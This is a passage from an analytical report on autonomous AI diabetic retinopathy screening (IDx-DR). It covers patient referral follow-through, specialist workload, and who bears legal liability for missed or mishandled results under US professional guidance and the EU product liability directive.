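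The gain reported in the review is about one extra completed referral for every four patients referred, although the review describes them as patients "screened". If a clinic flags 17% of the people it tests, as in the earlier illustration of 1,000 patients, it would have to screen about 24 people to get one extra completed referral.

The other two American studies also have limitations. Liu and colleagues compared flagged patients with people who had only been told to get an examination, as ACCESS did. Attendance in their study was 33% after three months and 55% after a year, so a clinic that stops checking early will record lower attendance than one that waits. Dow and colleagues counted only appointments at the university's own eye institute, so a patient who saw an eye doctor elsewhere counted as a no-show. Their program also wasn't fully autonomous, because it used the software to assist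 human graders, according to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*.

### Of 100 people correctly flagged

Suppose IDx-DR correctly flags 100 people with more than mild retinopathy. At the 87% sensitivity measured in its main trial, it will have missed about 15 others with the disease. The table uses the attendance rates from ACCESS and from Dow and colleagues because both studies used this software.

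| | 64% attend | 35.5% attend |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 115 | 115 |
| Missed by the software | 15 | 15 |
| Flagged but not examined | 36 | 64 |
| Flagged and examined | 64 | 36 |

At the higher attendance rate, more than twice as many people are lost through missed appointments as through the software's errors, and at the lower rate more than four times as many. The two losses would be equal if about 85% of referred patients attended, a rate that only the Thai program exceeded.

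Buying a more sensitive device would do little about this. With a sensitivity of 96%, the software would flag 110 of the 115, and at the lower attendance rate 39 people would get an examination instead of 36. Keeping the old device but raising attendance to 64% would get 64 people examined. A clinic with attendance like Stanford's would probably do better to spend money on someone to phone patients than on a better algorithm.

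The two kinds of loss aren't equally bad for each patient. Someone who skips the appointment knows about the result and may go later, as many of Liu's patients did, whereas someone the software missed has been told to come back in a year. But the software's misses are mostly mild cases, and the people who skip the appointment could include some with severe disease. The example also assumes that people with real disease attend at the same rate as people with false alarms, but their actual rate could be higher or lower.

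Screening may get more people with the disease to an eye doctor than routine referral does, even when 64 of 100 flagged people never go. If all 115 people with the disease had received only a routine referral and 22% had gone, as in ACCESS, an eye doctor would have examined about 25 of them, compared with 36 of the flagged people. The comparison is rough because it combines different studies and age groups.

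According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), a trial in Tanzania uses British-certified graders to decide which participants have disease that needs referral. Its main outcome is the share of those people who reach the eye clinic within eight weeks, which falls both when the software misses a patient and when a referred patient doesn't attend. The researchers planned to enroll 2,364 adults in a region where only 42% of referred patients had been attending. One group gets the software's result and face-to-face counseling immediately. The other gets the same counseling by phone two to four weeks later, after an eye doctor in training has graded the images.

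Cleland and colleagues published the trial in The Lancet Global Health in 2026, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's page *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the study, has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions.

### Who is reached and who is missed

Testing people at a visit they were already making reaches patients whom ordinary referral has missed. In ACCESS, 35 of the 164 participants had never had a diabetic eye examination. Of these, 63% were Black and 83% had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, compared with 28% and 37% of those who had been examined before. Everyone in the software group got an examination, so there was no gap by race or income at that step.

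When Wolf and colleagues adjusted for several factors together, only the duration of diabetes was still linked to having had an earlier eye examination. The people who had never had one were often recently diagnosed. Their lack of an examination still matters, because most of them had type 2 diabetes, for which American guidelines recommend one at diagnosis.

The gap may reappear at follow-up. The nine people who did not follow up on a positive result were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid than the 16 who did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nine people are too few to support a conclusion. In the referral group, by contrast, 10 of 32 Black participants completed an examination, compared with 6 of 42 White participants. In Rwanda, men were more likely to attend than women, and rural residents more likely than people in towns, so it isn't safe to assume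 which patients will fail to attend.

Better American evidence may come from a randomized trial at federally qualified health centers, which serve many low-income patients. According to Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics*, the trial tests whether giving patients results during a routine visit improves detection and referral follow-through. It targets patients who have gone 11 months without screening and face barriers of time, travel and cost.

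### What referrals do to specialists' time

Software can save specialists time if it removes patients from their waiting rooms, but it can take up more of their time if it sends patients who would not otherwise have come. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) studied the favorable case in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. The trial took place at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where more patients come without appointments than the three retina specialists can see.

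The researchers randomized 105 clinic days. Every day, staff photographed the eligible patients with diabetes and ran IDx-DR on the images. On the 54 control days, these patients saw a specialist regardless of the result. On the other 51 days, patients with a negative result went home and were advised to have a general eye examination in three months as a precaution. Other patients with diabetes took their places.

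On days when the software's results counted, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on control days. The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both kinds of day, and the increase came from 331 patients whom the software sent home. The number of treatments scheduled per day didn't rise (0.61, compared with 0.70 on control days), so there is no sign yet that the freed time led to more people being treated.

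The paper also reports that specialists' productivity rose by a factor of 2.65 after adjusting for patient complexity. The adjustment seems to give all 858 diabetes patients the specialists saw on those days the average severity of the 163 whom the software referred, so the figure is probably much too high. Abramoff is the lead author, so the company has the same interest here as in ACCESS.

In Rangpur, patients were already waiting to see a specialist, and the software took some of them out of the line. Many of the people tested in an American family practice are not waiting to see one, so a positive result can add a patient to the eye clinic's workload. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* names the capacity to see referred patients as an important constraint on screening in primary care and community settings.

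False alarms take up some of that capacity. In an early Australian study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested a different system on 193 patients. It flagged 17, of whom only 2 had disease that needed a referral, so an eye clinic would have used 15 appointments on people who didn't need them. Those false alarms add to the clinic's work compared with a perfect test or with patients who never come, but giving all 193 patients the recommended yearly examination would have taken 193 appointments, rather than 17, to find the same two people.

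Failed photographs may take up more appointments than false alarms do. Leigh and colleagues list 29% of images as ungradable in Liu's study and 35% in Dow's, neither of which used drops. The Massachusetts clinics described earlier had more failed examinations (28%) than positive results (18%). If they referred everyone without a result, they would send more people to eye doctors because of bad pictures than because of suspected disease.

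IDx-DR doesn't grade its positive results, so more detailed results would help eye clinics decide whom to see first. Poschkamp and colleagues want the software's report to include image quality, suspected severity, urgency, a recommended follow-up interval and the patient's other risk factors.

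## Who is liable for a wrong result

A woman might get a negative result, not see an eye doctor, and lose some of her sight to retinopathy that was already visible in her photographs. She could sue her family doctor, the clinic or the company that made the software, but it isn't clear she would win against any of them. There doesn't seem to be a published court decision about an autonomous retinal device. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that the legal system has established ways to handle suits against physicians and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. Patients may have settled claims privately, which would set no precedent.

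### Three kinds of claim

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor failed in a duty of care, not just that the outcome was bad. Usually this means showing that the doctor departed from medical custom or acted unreasonably given what doctors knew at the time.

In a product liability claim, the patient argues that the device was defective, and in some legal systems the company must pay for a defect even if it was careful. She can also accuse the company of ordinary negligence. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* gives the example of a company that tests its software on the same data it used for training, which makes the software look more accurate than it is.

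A contract claim usually belongs to the clinic, because it signed the agreement. If the company promised that the software would meet its FDA-cleared specifications and the software doesn't, the clinic can claim for breach of contract.

The same article summarizes a well-known analysis of malpractice risk, in which legal scholars distinguished eight scenarios by whether the AI's advice matches standard care, whether it is correct, and whether the doctor follows it. They expected the doctor to face liability in only two: rejecting correct advice that matches standard care, and following incorrect advice that departs from it. In experiments, simulated jurors often did not hold the doctor liable even in the second of these. The article concludes that following a well-tested autonomous system should usually protect a doctor. One of its authors is Abramoff, whose company benefits if doctors accept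 this conclusion.

A negative retinal result doesn't quite fit these scenarios. Telling the patient to come back in a year is standard care if the retina is healthy but not if it is badly damaged, and the family doctor can't tell which is the case. A court would probably judge the doctor by what the doctor could have known, so the doctor is unlikely to be held liable.

These rules could leave the woman without compensation. In its main trial, IDx-DR missed about 13 of every 100 people with more than mild retinopathy, and the FDA authorized it on those figures. If her doctor followed the label and the company tested the software properly, neither was negligent. Software that misses 13 cases in 100 meets its specifications, so the clinic has no contract claim, and the company could argue that an error rate it disclosed is not a defect. How much a maker's promise to accept liability helps patients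 therefore depends mostly on whether it covers these expected misses.

### The argument for making the maker pay

According to its *Company Overview*, Digital Diagnostics "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms" and is unique in doing so. This fits Abramoff and colleagues' definition of autonomous AI, under which the creator takes on "medical liability".

Under an American Medical Association policy first adopted in 2019 and reaffirmed in 2025, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept" liability that arises directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. They should do so through insurance and in their agreements with users. Under a second policy, physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026),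 an American Medical Association resolution, reprints the relevant policies.

The argument for holding the company liable is that whoever can best reduce a risk should pay when it causes harm. Only the company can retrain the software or change the threshold at which it flags a patient. A family doctor can't see that the software has overlooked a hemorrhage, so making the doctor pay wouldn't prevent the next miss. Spear, Ehrenfeld and Miller (2023), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery*, also want liability to fall on whoever can best reduce the risk. They add that IDx-DR is so precise that its maker holds liability insurance, but this is weak evidence of precision because doctors hold liability insurance too.

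A company can also spread the cost. As an invented example, suppose the software misses the disease in 13 of every 1,000 people it tests, and one miss in 100 leads to a payment of $200,000. That averages $26 a test, which the company can add to its price. A malpractice insurer could spread the same cost across many doctors, but raising family doctors' premiums would not improve the software.

The main weakness of this argument is that liability also changes what companies build. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape both their software's recommendations and the records on which later claims depend. A company that pays for missed disease but not for false alarms has a reason to flag more patients, which would send more people to eye clinics that are already short of appointments. It also has a reason to reject more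 photographs, because an ungradable result returns the decision to the clinic. The FDA would have to review a large change of this kind, so the danger is limited, but a new product could have a cautious threshold from the start. In Chan's analysis, the best rule for medical AI depends on what the records can show, and it could be strict liability (liability without fault), negligence, or no liability.

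### What the promise leaves out

The review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abramoff and others have also written that makers should be liable when a clinic uses the device properly and within its label, and that providers remain responsible for using it properly. This division is sensible, but it leaves the clinic with a lot of responsibility. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* adds that liability should shift toward the maker as autonomy increases, provided the clinician can prove that the tool was used exactly as intended. Clinicians could easily overlook this condition. A clinic that wants to rely on the maker's liability should therefore keep the photographs and a record that the patient was eligible.

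Suppose a clinic tests a man whose file contains an old diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software wrongly clears him. The label excludes people with known retinopathy, so the company could refuse to pay. The clinic might argue that the software would have made the same mistake with an eligible patient who had the same retinas, but that argument probably wouldn't help if the contract covers only use within the label. The doctor would also have trouble defending the decision to test him, because the diagnosis was in the file.

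Using a device outside its label isn't necessarily careless. The ACCESS researchers tested children and young adults, whom the label also excludes, but they had a retina specialist check every image. A clinic that tested the same groups without a specialist's check would take on much of the risk itself.

The company's two descriptions of its promise may also mean different things. "Medical liability" suggests that the company takes the place of the doctor who would have read the photographs. Liability for "performance" could mean only that the software must be as accurate overall as the company claims. If so, the woman in the example might get nothing, because one miss doesn't show that overall accuracy has fallen.

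A fair way to apply the first reading is to ask whether a competent human grader would have flagged the same photographs. If so, the company would be liable for the miss, much as a careless grader would be. If the only hemorrhages were outside the area photographed, no grader could have found them, and the miss would be due to the limits of the test.

The contract may limit the promise further. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* explains that companies can cap the total they will pay a hospital and can require the hospital to cover the costs when its own staff caused the harm. Digital Diagnostics' overview mentions neither a cap nor any exclusions, so a clinic would have to check its own agreement for them. The patient hasn't signed that agreement and may not be able to enforce it.

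### The argument that the physician stays answerable

State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), guidance from the boards' national federation (FSMB), states that the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for any resulting harm. The federation applies the same standard to any other tool a doctor uses. The doctor chooses the tool and the patient, and so must be able to justify the choice.

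Under the guidance, doctors should know how a tool was designed and what data its developers trained it on. They should also have a reason for following the tool's advice, because simply implementing it may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. Even if nobody can follow the algorithm's reasoning step by step, the doctor should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

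A family doctor can't explain how IDx-DR reached a particular retinal result, since the device doesn't report which signs it found. The doctor could say that the patient was eligible, that the software accepted the photographs and that the device did well in a trial. Those are good reasons to trust the result, even though they don't explain it. Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, took the view that a clinician who cannot understand how an algorithm reached its prediction can't reasonably be accountable for it. For retinal screening, this seems fairer than holding the clinician accountable for the prediction, as long as the clinician remains accountable for choosing a suitable patient and acting on the result.

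The federation wants boards to scrutinize doctors more closely as a tool's work comes to resemble the practice of medicine, whereas the American Medical Association wants the maker to take over liability when software works autonomously. These positions are partly compatible, because a board can discipline a doctor but a court decides who compensates the patient. Still, a doctor could find it strange to face closer scrutiny for the one part of the examination for which the maker has promised to accept liability.

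The association isn't entirely consistent either. Another of its policies calls for a "qualified human" who can intervene in medical decisions that involve AI, with few exceptions. It defines this person as a physician who could provide the same service without the AI, which rules out most family doctors when the service is reading retinas. In June 2026 the association also adopted a policy that such tools should work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Expecting more direction from physicians makes it easier for a maker to argue that a physician shares the blame.

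*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that under English law the clinician should remain "the legally accountable decision-maker" even when software is more accurate than doctors on average. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. Berz argues that a doctor has a duty to use or follow AI only if an institution has validated it and the doctor has enough information to make an informed judgment. This moves some of the burden of justification to the people who design and approve the software.

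Berz assumes that a professional will assess the software's output, which she considers true of most medical AI, but a family doctor who receives a retinal result does not assess it. Her test may still protect that doctor, because many doctors would accept following an authorized device used within its label, and doing so is logical. She also points out that if a company or clinic controls the relevant records and fails to keep them, a court may draw conclusions against it.

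### Four cases

The two views disagree less when applied to particular errors. The table uses IDx-DR's label.

| | What the label required | Who could have prevented the harm | If the maker answers for the output | If the physician stays answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss on good images | Advice to retest in 12 months | The maker, or a doctor who knew of symptoms | The maker pays | The physician answers but has a strong defense |
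| A positive result never passed on | Physician review and immediate referral | The clinic | The clinic pays | The physician and clinic answer |
| An ungradable result with no retest | Immediate retest or referral | The clinic | The clinic pays | The physician and clinic answer |
| Glaucoma missed | Advice to see an eye care provider about glaucoma | The clinic, by explaining what the test leaves out | The promise doesn't apply | The physician answers if nobody explained this or if there were warning signs |

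The choice between the two views makes much difference only when the system misses disease on good images. Even with the maker's promise, the patient may have to show that a correct result would have saved her sight. In English law, for instance, she must prove that this is more likely than not. The company could reply that many referred patients never see an eye doctor, so she might not have gone. A court should consider her own habits before average attendance rates. If she has kept every other medical appointment, the company's reply is weak.

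A positive result can fail to reach the patient in several ways. According to Digital Diagnostics' *Close the care gap* (2025), the software sends results directly to the patient's electronic record and produces a printable report. If the result arrives and nobody opens it, the clinic is at fault. Even if an assistant misfiled it, the clinic is often liable as the employer. The maker should be liable only if its software sent the wrong result or failed to send one. An unopened result also resembles the first of the two risky malpractice scenarios, because the software gave correct advice and the doctor didn't act on it. Under the medical boards' guidance, a doctor can't ignore a result and must document how it affected the patient's care.

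With an ungradable result, the software has correctly reported that it can't answer. Other devices do this too, including AEYE-DS, which has a separate output for images of insufficient quality, according to Innolitics' *K221183*. A clinic that then sends the patient home for a year would have a weak defense, because a retest or referral costs little. Berz notes that English courts have been willing to question a decision not to refer even when serious harm was unlikely. In the IDx-DR trial, patients with ungradable results had a roughly one-in-four chance of disease, which makes the decision much harder to defend. The company could share the blame if its training never covered what to do after an ungradable result. It would bear most of the blame if the software had accepted plainly unreadable photographs, because the clinic would then have had no reason to retest.

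The glaucoma case is the hardest on the patient because everyone may have followed the rules. The software doesn't check for glaucoma, and the label says so. If the doctor told her that the result covered only diabetic retinopathy and that she still needed a full eye examination, neither the doctor nor the company seems to have done anything wrong. If the clinic told her that her eyes were fine, she has a reasonable complaint against it, especially if she then canceled an eye appointment. It is fair to argue that a company selling an eye test should also report an obviously enlarged optic cup, but this would be difficult to turn into a legal claim while the label states the limitation clearly.

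*When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable?* (Nature, July 2026) recommends a staging system, based on how large a role AI plays in the patient's care, to help identify who is responsible when care fails. This is promising because it would get doctors and companies to agree on their roles before anything goes wrong. But the system would work poorly if each device had only one stage. IDx-DR does all of the reading and none of the follow-up, and in two of the four cases the software did its part correctly, so a separate stage for each step would suit screening better.

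### One report to the FDA

The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunctions involving medical devices. As of May 30, 2026, its Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) page for retinal diagnostic software listed one report for 2025, with glaucoma and raised eye pressure as the patient problems. The page covers devices from AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk but doesn't identify which one was involved. A search for the underlying report found nothing.

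The two problem codes fit two plausible explanations of the report. The more obvious one is that it describes the fourth case, in which a patient with a reassuring result turned out to have glaucoma. The other is that the drops used to widen the pupil caused a sudden rise in eye pressure, which can happen in rare cases in people whose eyes drain poorly. If so, the software may have made no error, and the questions would be about how the clinic chose and monitored the patient.

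One report in a year is almost no evidence about how often the software is wrong. The Massachusetts clinics described earlier got results from about 2,900 examinations. If one patient in ten had more than mild retinopathy and the software was as sensitive as IDx-DR in its trial, it would have missed about 37 people at those clinics alone.

Most of those misses would never be reported, because patients with negative results usually don't see a specialist. If an eye doctor finds retinopathy a year later, it may look like new disease, and the doctor may not know that software had cleared the patient. Many misses also cause no serious harm, so they might not qualify for a report. Makers must report serious injuries they learn about, but the FDA's rule doesn't require physicians' offices to report anything, and these devices are designed for those offices.

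The American Medical Association opposes coverage of AI systems whose contracts forbid users from disclosing flaws or patient harm, and wants whoever enforces such a clause to take on the liability. There is no sign that the retinal screening companies use these clauses, but a buyer could easily check the contract.

Recalls are another possible warning sign. A study reported in Optometry Times (2025) found that recalls of AI devices were uncommon and concentrated among products with no reported clinical validation. Nearly half came within a year of authorization. This is mildly reassuring about retinal software, because the FDA requires clinical testing for it, though a recall also depends on someone noticing a fault.

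### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classifies software, including AI, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, whether the software runs on a clinic's computer or on a remote server, as IDx-DR does. If a defect injures someone, the manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness.

The directive replaces a law from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date corrected from the original (Baird, 2026). Member states have until December 9 of that year to write it into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while twelve other countries had draft laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The older rules will still matter for devices already in use.

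The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose what it knows in a form that people can understand. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused harm, the court can presume it. This could help a patient who has no way of finding out why the software cleared her. A company may still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product, although countries can restrict that defense.

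Autonomy doesn't change these rules. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that EU law doesn't scale liability to a system's level of autonomy, although the European Parliament recommended something of the kind in 2017. In practice, autonomy should still matter. The maker of a tool that assists a radiologist can argue that the radiologist's own reading caused the harm, but the maker of an autonomous device can't, because the device works without such a reader.

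Patients who get a false alarm will probably get little from the directive. A day's lost wages doesn't count as damage by itself, and distress counts only if it amounts to a medically recognized injury. National law still governs the doctor's liability, so the directive doesn't change the liability of a clinic that never passed on a positive result.

The directive is most relevant when the software misses disease in good images, but even then the patient has a claim only if the software was defective as well as wrong. Courts will have to decide whether software that misses a known share of cases is defective each time it misses one. If it is, the law will give European patients roughly the protection that Digital Diagnostics seems to promise by contract. If not, no-fault liability will mainly help patients screened by software that was less accurate than it should have been.
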